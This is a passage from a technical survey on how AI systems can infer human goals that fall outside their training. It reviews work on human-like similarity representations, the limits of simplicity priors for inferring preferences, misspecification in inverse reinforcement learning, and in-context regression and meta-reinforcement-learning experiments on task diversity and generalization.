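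Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested a version of this idea. They begin with a learner that predicts a person's ratings of new actions from ratings of old ones:

$$\hat y = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y.$$

Here $y$ holds the known ratings, $K$ the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ the similarities between rated and new actions. With a single rated action, the formula multiplies that action's rating by its similarity to the new action. If stealing candy is rated −2 and the learner puts the similarity between stealing candy and shoplifting at 0.8, it predicts −1.6 for shoplifting. A learner that puts the similarity at 0.1 predicts −0.2, which rates shoplifting as hardly wrong at all.

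Wynn and colleagues prove that the error grows as the learner's similarities diverge from the person's, and that mistakes in $K_*$ increase it more than equal mistakes in $K$. The proof covers a very simplified case, assuming among other things that all the similarities within each matrix are equal.

For the experiment with human data, Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of morally relevant actions, and people rated how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to one another. The team also obtained similarities from 16 models that convert text to numbers and from four GPT models. They gave each set of similarities to a simple learner, which could not change them. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner chose among 25 of the actions and received noisy human ratings as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 with no further learning. The team repeated this 100 times for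 each language model.

Learners whose similarities were closer to the human ones earned higher ratings and chose fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the 25 unseen actions. The learners received only similarities from the language models, so the models' other abilities can't explain the difference. In separate simulations with artificial ratings, learners whose similarities were too far from the true ones did worse than a baseline that used no similarities.

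The team then repeated the study with ten kinds of judgment, including honesty and fairness. The pattern held for all except ratings of how difficult an action would be. For those, human-like similarities had no statistically significant effect on the unseen actions, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the individual. In a control test where the reward was the number of characters in the description, human-like similarities were not the best choice. They help with things people care about but don't make a learner better in general.

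It is unclear how far these results carry over to recognizing an unfamiliar goal. In every run, the learner was tested on the value it had just learned, so only the actions were new. It also received ratings, whereas an assistant watching someone cross a room gets none. Encouragingly, one fixed set of similarities worked for many different values, which suggests that a human-like encoder could retain distinctions that matter for goals its designer never considered. Someone would still have to supply evidence about how those distinctions bear on the new goal. The evidence about people is also narrow, since the ratings were averages over English-speaking internet users in the United States.

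### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle the matter

Another hopeful argument is based on simplicity. A network trained on thousands of varied goals could memorize a separate rule for each one, or it could learn a single procedure for working out what a person with any given goal would do. Past some number of goals, the single procedure is simpler. If training favors simple solutions, the network will learn that procedure, which will also work for goals outside the training family.

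Both steps are conjectures, and a bias toward simplicity could also have the opposite effect. When the only training goals are red and blue, counting colors is far simpler than planning for arbitrary goals, so the bias would lead to the misassignment. The argument holds only if the training goals are varied enough to make the specialized solution more complicated than the general one. Experiments would have to determine how much variety is enough.

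Relying on simplicity to find out what people want has a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain this behavior with a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes.

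The paper's first theorem is that any reward function fits the behavior, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. More observation can't help, because the observer has already seen all of the behavior. Whatever an assistant then does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behavior.

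The natural reply is that such explanations are contrived and that a sensible observer would prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation down. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that fit any behavior:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do, at every moment.
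- The person hates everything they do and unfailingly picks the worst option.

Each of the three explanations is at most slightly longer than the shortest one that fits the behavior. The program for that shortest explanation reproduces the behavior by running its planner on its reward, and a few more lines of code turn the behavior into any of the three. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation that fits and is about equally simple. For example, if "wants the nearest object and is good at getting it" fits, then so does "wants to avoid the nearest object and always fails."

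These results are proofs that assume the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would accept as true is more complicated than the absurd ones. They argue that a faithful account of human error would need a lot of detail. It would have to include, for example, that the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods in one experiment, and that the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

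They conclude that behavior alone can't tell an observer what someone wants. The observer also needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. Rawat and Rust describe a related ambiguity in economics, where, without further restrictions, behavior does not determine a person's preferences, beliefs and patience all at once.

A goal-inference network avoids the absurd explanations because its training data already contain assumptions about how people act on their goals. Every simulated person comes with a known goal and a fixed way of acting on it, so the network never has to choose among all possible planners. Schwarzer and colleagues make this argument for training on behavior paired with known rewards. Trained networks may therefore succeed despite the theorem, but the theorem shows that their success depends on the designer's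 assumptions about people, which can be wrong.

### When the goal is available but the model of people is wrong

The person who wants the nearest object behaves sensibly, and the assistant errs because that goal is missing from its training. A more forgiving model of human mistakes would not help. The smoker who wants to quit presents the opposite problem if the training goals include wanting to quit but the simulated people with that goal mostly refrain from smoking. Adding more goals would not correct that error.

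Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the second kind of error. They let the learner consider every possible reward function and give it unlimited data, so any error must come from the behavioral model. They prove that a learner using Ramachandran and Amir's behavioral model will infer a reward with the right best actions as long as real people choose their best actions more often than any others. For example, it does little harm if simulated people make mistakes 10 percent of the time and real people 30 percent. The smoker violates this condition because the action that best serves the goal is not the one the smoker takes most often. A learner that assumes flawless behavior has no such tolerance for error in its model.

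Errors about how much people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, are more dangerous. If the learner makes either one, none of the standard models guarantees that the best actions under the inferred reward are the right ones. This first analysis treated an inferred reward as either right or wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all courses of action identically, to 1. They prove that, for a wide class of models, if the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the error cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

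The reason is that different rewards can produce the same behavior. If people discount by $\beta_1$, adding

$$k\,[\beta_1 h(s') - h(s)]$$

to their reward changes nothing they do, for any function $h$ and any number $k$, where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. A learner that assumes $\beta_2$ can't cancel the whole term. It is left with $k(\beta_1 - \beta_2)h(s')$, and even when the two discount factors nearly agree, a large enough $k$ makes this remainder swamp everything the person actually cares about.

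Tiny errors in the predicted actions can be just as harmful. Someone who very slightly prefers red and someone who very slightly prefers blue both choose almost at random, so a slight error in the behavioral model is enough to make a learner mistake one for the other. Their rankings are opposite, and the measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it counts this mistake as the largest possible error. The theorems concern worst cases like these and don't establish how often they occur among real people. The standard models also assume that people already know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out, and proves guarantees for some methods and impossibility results for other cases.

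Restricting the set of possible goals can remove some of the worst cases. In Skalse and Abate's example, the learner knows that the person values exactly one transition between states and nothing else. The discount factor then does not affect which behavior is best, so a mistake about it does no harm. Their 2022 paper also sketches how a well-matched bias helps. If people's goals fall in some restricted set with probability $1-\delta$, the learner prefers goals from that set, and its behavioral model is accurate enough for goals of that kind, then the learner infers an equivalent goal with probability at least $1-\delta$.

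Training on a narrow family of goals can therefore protect an assistant from the effects of mistakes about how people act, provided people's goals belong to that family. If the family also includes wanting the nearest object, or wanting something nobody has listed, a small mistake about behavior can again lead to a large mistake about goals.

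## Regression experiments on how diverse the training tasks must be

With human goals, it is hard to measure how much variety a network needs before it learns a general procedure. Researchers have measured this for a much simpler kind of task, predicting the output of a linear function.

Each task is a hidden list of $d$ numbers, the weight vector $w$. A program draws random inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, each also a list of $d$ numbers, and computes

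$$y_i = w^{\top} x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The network reads several inputs with their outputs and predicts the output for one more input. Its parameters no longer change at this stage, so it has to work out the task from the examples in front of it, an ability called *in-context learning*. The network is usually a small *transformer*, the architecture behind modern language models, which the researchers train from scratch.

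The formula is the same weighted sum that many systems use for rewards, with $w$ in place of $\theta$. Read as a reward, each example gives the network a rough measure of how much a person likes one situation, so the setup doesn't depend on a model of the person's behavior, which could be wrong. The experimenter decides exactly which weight vectors appear in training and can place a test task at any distance from them. For many priors, the best possible answer is also easy to compute.

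### The number of training tasks

Early experiments of this kind drew a new weight vector for every training prompt. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the set of training tasks is finite. They drew $M$ vectors of eight weights from a standard normal distribution, trained a transformer on those alone, and tested it on new vectors from the same distribution. Each prompt contained up to 16 examples, with a noise variance of 0.25.

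They compared the transformer with two exact Bayesian estimators. The prior of the first contains only the $M$ training tasks, so its estimate of $w$ is an average of the listed vectors, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The second is *ridge regression*,

$$\hat w = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^{\top} y,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ holds the outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Ridge regression is the best estimator when $w$ can be any vector from the normal distribution.

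With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the first estimator, doing very well on the listed tasks and poorly on new ones. As the list grew, its predictions moved toward ridge regression. Varying the number of prompts per task revealed a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (roughly 16,000 to 33,000). Below the threshold, more prompts per task made the transformer rely more on the list, while above it they made the transformer more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

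Exact inference over the list would have given a lower training loss, so here training did not lead to the Bayesian solution for the training family. The transformer also beat an estimator that spread each listed vector into a bell curve of the best possible width, so it had not merely learned a blurred version of the list.

The threshold rose slowly with the number of weights, to about $2^{15}$ tasks for 16 weights and $2^{16}$ for 32. This slow growth is encouraging for goals with many features, because the volume of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights. Giving a small transformer more capacity also raised the threshold, while a stronger penalty on large parameters lowered it but somewhat reduced accuracy.

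Below the threshold, the transformers first approached ridge regression but later moved back toward predictions based on the list of training tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive a similar order of events for documents with hidden topics. A predictor that works on new topics is available early, and one that stores the training topics emerges only after the training tokens outnumber the parameters of the process that generated the data. Longer training on a short list of simulated people could therefore make a learner worse at recognizing unfamiliar goals.

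All the new tasks in the 2023 experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. They correspond to new goals inside the trained range, such as a trade-off between color and distance that falls between two trained trade-offs.

### The spread of training tasks

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested transformers on tasks outside the training range. Each task was a vector of ten weights with length one, and so a point on the surface of a ten-dimensional sphere. They chose one point as the pole and drew training tasks uniformly from a *spherical cap*, the set of all points on the sphere within an angle $\phi$ of the pole. They trained 12 transformers, one for each $\phi$ from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on bands of tasks 5° wide at increasing angles from the pole. Each prompt had 50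 examples.

If the weights described preferences, the pole would represent a typical person, and a narrow cap would represent a population of similar people. With a cap of 90°, some simulated people would be indifferent to the typical mix of preferences, but none would have goals opposed to it. A test task at 175° from the pole would represent someone who wants almost exactly the opposite of what the typical person wants.

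Transformers trained on caps narrower than about 120° specialized: they solved new tasks inside the cap, but their error grew outside it. With caps of about 120° or wider, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle, including 175°, which is 55° from the nearest training task in a 120° cap. With a noise variance of 0.25, the transition moved to about 135°.

The transition stayed near 120° when the team changed the number of weights, even down to three, and when they used two, three or ten layers. When the output was one of two classes instead of a number, the transition came at about 135°. The team also tried a nonlinear task with 12 parameters, in which the hidden function was a tiny neural network. The transition came at about 60° when they drew all the parameters from one sphere, and at about 135° when they drew each layer's parameters from a separate sphere.

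In ten dimensions, a 120° cap contains about 94 percent of the sphere's surface, and a 135° cap contains more than 99 percent. The transformers therefore learned to handle tasks far from any training task only after training on most of the possible directions. In three dimensions, a 120° cap contains only 75 percent of the surface, so no single percentage marks the transition.

To see how the spread of tasks interacts with their number, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more transformers, four for each combination of 12 cap sizes and 10 list lengths between 4 and 2,048 tasks. They counted an error as low if it was below 1 percent of the largest possible error, and found three regimes:

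| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | Tasks opposite the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Few | High error | High error |
| Many, from a narrow cap | Low error | High error |
| Many, from a wide cap | Low error | Low error |

The border of the last regime ran diagonally, so the number of training tasks and their spread could partly make up for each other, but neither was enough alone. A transformer trained on 2,048 tasks from a narrow cap still failed on the far side of the sphere, and one trained on a handful of tasks from the whole sphere didn't learn to solve others.

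These lists were much shorter than the threshold Raventós and colleagues found, though the two teams used different networks and criteria for success. The number of tasks that is enough in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many simulated people an assistant needs.

### Why transformers can do better than exact inference

The Bayesian estimator for a cap assigns zero prior probability to the rest of the sphere, and its estimate $\hat w$ is the posterior average of the vectors in the cap. Goddard and colleagues place this estimate inside the cap. But an average of different unit vectors has length less than one, so the estimate lies in the cap's *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of vectors in the cap. Their conclusion still holds because the hull meets the sphere only in the cap, and the true $w$ is elsewhere on the sphere.

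Leaving noise aside, the average squared error in predicting outputs equals the squared distance between $\hat w$ and $w$. For a cap of 120° and a task at 175°, the closest vector in the cap is 55° away, which gives an error of $2 - 2\cos 55° \approx 0.85$. The closest point in the cap's convex hull would give about 0.25, and predicting zero every time would give 1. With many examples and little noise, the posterior concentrates near the closest vector in the cap, so the Bayesian estimator has an error near 0.85, while the transformer's error is close to zero.

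The model succeeds because it does not reach the optimum for its own training tasks. Above the transition, the transformers performed much like *ordinary least squares*, which picks the weights that best fit the examples without assuming that some weights are more likely than others, but they were slightly less accurate. Without noise, least squares can recover ten weights exactly from ten examples, but the transformers still had a small error.

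Below the transition, the specialized transformers beat least squares on tasks inside their cap when a prompt contained only a few examples. Two examples leave eight of the ten dimensions undetermined, and a prior over $w$ helps estimate them. Someone who knows that $w$ lies within 15° of the pole can guess the pole and have an error of at most 0.07 before seeing any examples. With long prompts this advantage disappeared, and the transformer trained on the 15° cap did worse than least squares even on tasks inside it.

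This suggests a reason for the transition. Knowing that a task lies in a 120° cap rules out only 6 percent of the sphere, so a transformer that doesn't use this fact has only slightly higher training loss. Noise makes prior knowledge useful for longer, because ten examples no longer determine the task, and the transition does come later with noise. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in three dimensions the same cap rules out 25 percent of the sphere and the transition is still at about 120°.

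A single network can also contain both kinds of solution. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on regression tasks, rolls of biased dice and other random sequences. On familiar tasks, the network's internal state was close to an average of learned vectors, one for each training task, with weights that approximated the Bayesian posterior. On unfamiliar tasks, the network could instead use statistics of the examples, which it encoded in directions nearly perpendicular to those vectors. This mechanism emerged only when the training tasks were diverse enough.

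### Specialization against breadth

Training an assistant on a narrow family of goals would make it quicker with typical people but worse with everyone else. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) finds the same trade-off in a mathematical analysis, where specializing in tasks confined to a few directions improves a model's performance on such tasks but makes it less robust to others.

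One compromise is to keep most simulated people typical and include a few extreme ones. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, analyze this choice for a Bayesian learner. After $T$ examples of a task $w^*$, the remaining error is at most about

$$\frac{C}{T}\log\frac{1}{\pi(w^*)},$$

where $\pi$ is the training density and $C$ a constant. Under a normal distribution, $\log(1/\pi)$ grows with the square of the distance from the center. Under a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which produces extreme values more often, it can grow only with the logarithm of the distance. For a single weight of 10, the two terms are roughly 100 and 9, leaving constants aside. If the density at $w^*$ is zero, the error need not vanish at all.

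Azizian and Hasan then trained transformers on linear regression, using task distributions with equal variance but different tails. The normal distribution gave the lowest error on test tasks near the center of the training distribution, and heavy-tailed distributions did so on tasks far from it. Heavy tails lost this advantage when there were few training tasks, because a small set contains too few extreme tasks.

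The spread of tasks can also differ from one weight to another. A set of simulated drivers might vary widely in how much they care about travel time and hardly at all in how much they care about hills. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derive an exact formula for the error in a simplified transformer with *linear attention*. When the weights vary independently, the part of the error that depends on the match between training and test tasks is

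$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i k_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the variance of weight $i$ among the test tasks and $k_i$ is a penalty that depends on training. The less a weight varied in training, the larger its penalty. The team proves this ordering for large enough training sets and conjectures that it always holds.

A cruder version of the measure sets $k_i$ to one divided by the training variance. Suppose the weight on color has a variance of 1.9 in training and the weight on distance has a variance of 0.1. For new people from the same population, the measure is 1. If the new people have the same total variance of 2 but differ only in how much they care about color, it is about 0.5. If they differ only in how much they care about distance, it is 10, and it would be infinite if the weight on distance had never varied in training.

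The full measure also accounts for noise and limited training data. For a standard two-layer transformer, it ranked test distributions by difficulty almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the cruder version.

Two of the team's results are counterintuitive. Adding more training tasks from the same distribution can increase the error on test tasks that match that distribution poorly. And when training tasks are few, the best training distribution may differ from the test distribution. Concentrating on the weights that vary most can help, because the network then learns a few directions well instead of many badly. These results concern average error, so a designer who applied this approach to human goals would improve the average partly by serving people with unusual preferences worse.

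### Features that never mattered in training

Every transformer in the cap experiments was trained on tasks that varied all ten weights, because even a 15° cap contains vectors that tilt toward each of the ten axes. The person who wants the nearest object is a harder case, because distance had a weight of zero for every simulated person.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, study the regression version of this problem with training tasks from two groups, each with its own set of directions. They prove that a linear-attention model can learn to solve any mixture of the two, including mixtures that had zero probability in training, and that its error falls to the noise level in the limit of long prompts. The model can therefore learn to solve any task in the *span* of the training tasks, meaning any weighted sum of them.

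For tasks that tilt out of the span by an angle $\theta$, the error is instead

$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $q$ is the number of directions in the span and also the average squared length of a test vector. The model recovers the part of the task that lies within the span and misses the rest, however many examples it sees. At 30° it misses a quarter of the variation that the task produces in the outputs. At 90° it misses everything and does no better than predicting zero. The team saw the same pattern in a transformer built like GPT-2, an early language model. Goddard and colleagues also cite Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), whose *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* reports that transformers fail when the test tasks are perpendicular to the training tasks.

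Wanting red and wanting blue lie at opposite ends of one axis, and wanting the nearest object is perpendicular to it. In Kwon and colleagues' setting, where the inputs are independent of one another, a model trained only on color would treat a person who wants the nearest object as having no preferences. In a home where color and distance are correlated because red objects tend to be nearer, the same kind of model would infer that the person prefers red.

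A real transformer can fail on a task even when the task lies in the span of its training tasks. The tasks in a 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet the transformer trained on them failed across most of the sphere. The theorem describes an idealized model trained on tasks centered on zero, and the tasks in a narrow cap are far from centered.

### From linear functions to human goals

Goddard and colleagues' main result is about a known kind of task with parameters outside the trained range. Like the training tasks, every test task was linear and depended on the same ten inputs. In the variants with classes or a small neural network, the function also had the same form in training and testing. If a preference for color over distance can have any strength and sign, their experiments suggest that a network trained on most combinations of strength and sign could handle the rest. They don't show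 that it could recognize a goal of a different form.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, tested transformers on forms of function they had not been trained on. They trained one transformer on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on weighted sums of squared inputs, and one on small neural networks. Each reached nearly zero error on new functions of the kind it was trained on. On the other kinds, it showed the regression equivalent of misassignment: its error approached that of the best function of the kind it was trained on, when fitted to the same examples.

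Wang and colleagues trained transformers on up to a million linear tasks, far above the 2023 threshold, but none learned to predict the other two kinds of function. A transformer trained on all three kinds did about as well on four further kinds as the best transformer trained on only one. On all four, the best was the one trained on small neural networks, which can approximate many other functions. Likewise, a learner trained on a more flexible family of simulated goals could more closely approximate a human goal outside that family.

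People's preferences often aren't linear. Someone who likes a room at 20 degrees dislikes 15 and 25 equally. If the temperatures in the examples are spread evenly around 20, the best linear fit has a slope of zero, and a network trained only on linear preferences would predict that temperature doesn't matter to this person.

An assistant also receives different evidence from the networks in these experiments. The networks saw a numerical score for every example, with up to 50 examples per prompt in Goddard and colleagues' work, and ten noise-free scores determine ten weights exactly. An assistant sees only people's choices, and often just a few. Goddard and colleagues' transformers lost their advantage over a narrow prior when given few examples, so an assistant trained on a broad family of goals would need to watch people for longer to tell what they want.

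## Reinforcement learning experiments with tasks outside the training range

The regression networks received a score for every example without acting, whereas a meta-RL agent has to try something in a new task before it receives a reward and can adjust. Tasks can also be unfamiliar in their *rewards* or in their *dynamics*, the rules by which actions change the state. For example, a robot that must run faster than it ever did in training has a new reward, while a robot whose knee motor now turns the wrong way has new dynamics. Only changed rewards bear directly on unfamiliar human goals, because rewards correspond to what a person wants.

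### Two ways to adapt

Some agents adapt through a learned encoder that summarizes the states, actions and rewards from the new task as a *context*. A policy then chooses actions based on the current state and that context. The parameters of both networks stay fixed while the agent adapts. PEARL, a common baseline, works this way. In RL², another baseline, the memory of a recurrent network serves as the context.

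Other agents adapt by gradient descent. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), training searches for starting parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few steps

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$$

produce a good policy for a new task. Here $L$ measures how badly the agent does on data from that task, and $\alpha$ is the step size.

Encoders tend to adapt from less data on familiar tasks. Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling* that an encoder isn't guaranteed to adapt to unfamiliar tasks, because its adaptation procedure is itself learned from the training tasks. More experience gives the procedure more input but doesn't necessarily improve its output. A gradient step uses the new task's own rewards, so the correction doesn't depend on the training tasks.

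Suppose a running robot was trained on target speeds from 0 to 1.5 meters per second, and its context is a single number that estimates the target speed. The new target is 2.75 meters per second. An encoder whose output never leaves the trained range will stay at least 1.25 too low, however many attempts the robot makes. Gradient descent on half the squared error, starting from an estimate of 0.75 with a step size of 0.1, removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step, so the error falls from 2 to 0.70 after 10 steps and to 0.01 after 50.

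This works only if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough. With a step size of 2.1, the estimate would overshoot and the error would grow by a tenth with each step. For a neural network, gradient descent reaches a local optimum at best. The agent also needs enough data from the new task, including rewards, for the loss on those data to represent the task.

*RL³* (Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2023) combines the two approaches. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm inside each new task and feeds the resulting value estimates to an RL² agent as extra inputs. Given enough exploration, these estimates approach the right values in any task, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. The combined agents earned more reward over long periods than plain RL² agents and did better on unfamiliar tasks. However, the added estimates also come from the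 new task's rewards.

### When a wider range of goals makes training fail

A guarantee about small steps along an exact gradient gives little assurance about a single step along a noisy gradient. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, tested MAML on one of the simplest benchmarks. A point starts at the center of a plane and must reach a target. The closer it gets, the higher its reward at each time step. The physics is the same in every task, so only the reward differs. The standard benchmark draws each target coordinate from −0.5 to 0.5. Mehta and colleagues changed only this range from the original settings and tested every agent on a grid of targets from −2 to 2 after one gradient step.

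| Range of each coordinate in training | Training runs that converged |
|---|---|
| −0.3 to 0.3 | 3 of 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 5 of 5 |
| −1 to 1 | 2 of 5 |
| −2 to 2 | 1 of 5 |

The standard agent handled targets outside its training range reasonably well. The agent with the widest range failed across the whole test area, even though it had trained on all of it. A wider range of tasks made generalization possible in the regression experiments of Goddard and colleagues, but here it made training fail. Tuning may be part of the reason, since the settings came from work that used the standard range.

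Mehta and colleagues trained a second network to tell apart the agent's behavior before and after adaptation, and used that network to choose which targets the agent would practice next. With this learned curriculum, the agent did much better inside the training range and also improved outside it.

The result did not hold for every task. When a simulated ant-like robot had to walk to a target, changing the training range made no visible difference. Mehta and colleagues suspect that other parts of the robot's reward, such as a penalty for effort, stabilized training. When the robot had to run at a given speed, it did better at low speeds outside the training range than at high speeds inside it. Standing still is easy, so a task's distance from the training range was a poor guide to its difficulty.

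Such results can be noisy, as they were for a simulated humanoid that had to run in a given direction. An agent trained on directions from 0° to 180° scored 221 at 30°, and one trained on the mirror-image half scored 81 at the mirror-image direction, although the two problems are equivalent. The gradient step often made an agent worse on directions where it already did badly, an effect known as *negative adaptation*.

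### Learning what an unfamiliar task rewards

Mendonca and colleagues apply gradient descent to a model of the task instead of to the policy. Their method, MIER, proceeds as follows when only rewards differ:

1. In training, fit a model that predicts the reward from the state, the action and a short context, in such a way that a few gradient steps on the context fit it to a new task. Train a policy that takes the same context as input.
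2. In the new task, collect a small batch of experience with its rewards.
3. Adjust the context by gradient descent until the model predicts those rewards better. If necessary, go on to adjust all the model's parameters.
4. Take the stored experience from the training tasks and replace each old reward with the model's prediction for the new task.
5. Train the policy further on this relabeled experience.

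The last two steps are needed because the adjusted context may be unlike any the policy has received. A speed estimate of 2.75 is of little use to a policy that has only received estimates up to 1.5. Old experience remains useful because the robot's physics are the same whatever its target. When the dynamics also differ, the model predicts the next state as well, and relabeling replaces the recorded next state with that prediction.

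Mendonca and colleagues tested their method, MIER, on two kinds of changed reward. A simulated cheetah trained on target speeds from 0 to 2.5 meters per second, or from 0 to 1.5 in a harder version, then had to run at 2.5 to 3. A simulated ant trained on directions covering three quarters of a circle, then had to run in directions from the remaining quarter. After 200 steps of experience for the cheetah and 400 for the ant, MIER matched the best earlier method on the easier speed task and beat all of them on the harder one. On the direction task, it beat the earlier methods tested by a wide margin. All the methods got worse as the new task moved farther from the training range.

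The tests of changed dynamics reversed the controls of some of the robot's joints. One joint always worked normally in training but was among those reversed in every test. MIER again performed best, and relabeling improved its performance on both robots. Each comparison is based on three training runs.

An earlier method, Meta-Q-Learning, also reuses old experience, but weights it by how likely it would be in the new task. Mendonca and colleagues object that the correct weight is zero when the new task shares no experience with the old ones. Reweighting a trained network's posterior fails for the same reason when the training prior excludes a goal. Relabeling avoids this problem because it gives old experience new rewards.

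A speed or a direction outside the trained range is still a familiar kind of goal. Because MIER can adjust all the parameters of its reward model, it might in principle learn a reward that depends on a feature that never mattered in training. The experiments didn't include such a reward.

### Preparing for the worst cases

A designer can also choose the training tasks so that fewer goals come as a surprise. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, look for the goals an agent handles worst and train on those. In their method, AdMRL, all tasks share the same dynamics, and the reward $r_\psi$ depends on parameters $\psi$. The agent learns a model $\phi$ of the dynamics, and training solves

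$$\min_\phi \max_\psi \bigl[\,\text{best possible return on } \psi - \text{return of the policy planned with } \phi\,\bigr].$$

The algorithm repeatedly gathers data and improves the model while the goal is fixed, then holds the model fixed and shifts the goal to widen the gap between the best policy and the agent's own.

A simulated ant trained on target velocities with both components between −3 and 3, and was then tested on targets with both components between −5 and 5. AdMRL's worst-case search left a smaller gap on the test targets than drawing training goals at random did. The search also did better with 18 preferences, where the reward was a weighted sum of 18 measurements of a cheetah's state. Random draws seldom land near the extremes of so many weights at once, whereas the search finds them directly. AdMRL needed at most 0.8 million steps of training experience, compared with 2.5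 million for PEARL and 80 million for MAML.

The experiment does not test goal inference, however, because AdMRL receives the reward function of each new task. The search also covers only a family of tasks that someone has specified. Lin and colleagues accept this limit, and argue that robustness to new tasks is hard and perhaps impossible when the family is unknown. Within a specified family, the same search could find the simulated people whose goals a goal-inference network infers incorrectly most often.

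As in regression, preparing for extreme goals makes a learner worse at ordinary ones. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built a system, DiAMetR, that trains several policies and chooses among them later. The first policy trains on the original tasks. Each of the others trains against an opponent that shifts the task distribution toward tasks the policy handles badly, but only within a set KL divergence of the original. This limit is larger for each successive policy. In use, the system tries the policies over 250 rounds and increasingly favors whichever earns the most reward.

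In a simplified case, an agent searches for a hidden target and returns to it once found. If each attempt reaches place $g$ with probability $d(g)$, finding a target there takes $1/d(g)$ attempts on average. To minimize the average number of attempts over the training tasks, the agent must make $d(g)$ proportional to the square root of how often $g$ was the target. A place that was the target one ten-thousandth as often as another therefore gets one hundredth as many visits. A place that was never the target gets none, so the expected time to find a target there is infinite. Ajay and colleagues prove that the ordinary policy's excess loss is also infinite in this case. Exact Bayesian inference likewise takes longer to recover a rare goal and can't recover one that was absent from training.

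The experiments covered three changes of reward and one of dynamics, each with training values from a limited range and test values increasingly far beyond it:

| Task | What changes | Training values | Farthest test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walks to a hidden target | Reward: distance of target | 0 to 0.5 | 0.65 to 0.7 |
| Robot arm finds an object | Reward: distance of object | 0 to 0.1 | 0.18 to 0.2 |
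| Robot arm pushes a block | Reward: distance of target | 0 to 0.5 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Vehicle steers through wind | Dynamics: wind strength | 0 to 0.05 | 0.08 to 0.09 |

DiAMetR matched or beat three encoder-based agents in every test, even though those agents also trained for 250 rounds on the test tasks. Its performance fell as the test tasks moved farther from the training range, but more slowly than theirs. Always using the most cautious policy did worse than DiAMetR when the shift from the training tasks was small.

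DiAMetR needs a model of what rewards look like in order to generate rewards beyond the training range. Ajay and colleagues built in the assumption that the reward peaks at one place and falls off around it. When they replaced this with a generic model, performance dropped. The assumption lets the system generate targets farther away, but not goals that depend on more than location, such as arriving quietly.

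More recent methods also extend a known family of tasks. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) generates practice data for neighboring tasks using a linear approximation of how rewards and dynamics change near a training task. This approximation is reasonable where rewards vary smoothly with some known parameter. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) sets a stricter test than many benchmarks by evaluating agents on a task distribution entirely different from the training distribution, though all the tasks share the same states and actions.

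### Varying the structure of tasks

Distances and speeds are single numbers, whereas many human goals have parts that depend on one another, such as making a meal. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, built a grid world called Banyan to study tasks like these. An agent combines and transforms objects until it has made a goal object. It receives a description of the goal object but not the recipe. The designer can vary three things independently:

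- The *layout* is the arrangement of walls and the starting positions of the objects.
- The *object assignment* determines which objects fill the slots of the recipe.
- The *topology* is the shape of the recipe, meaning which steps it contains and which depend on others.

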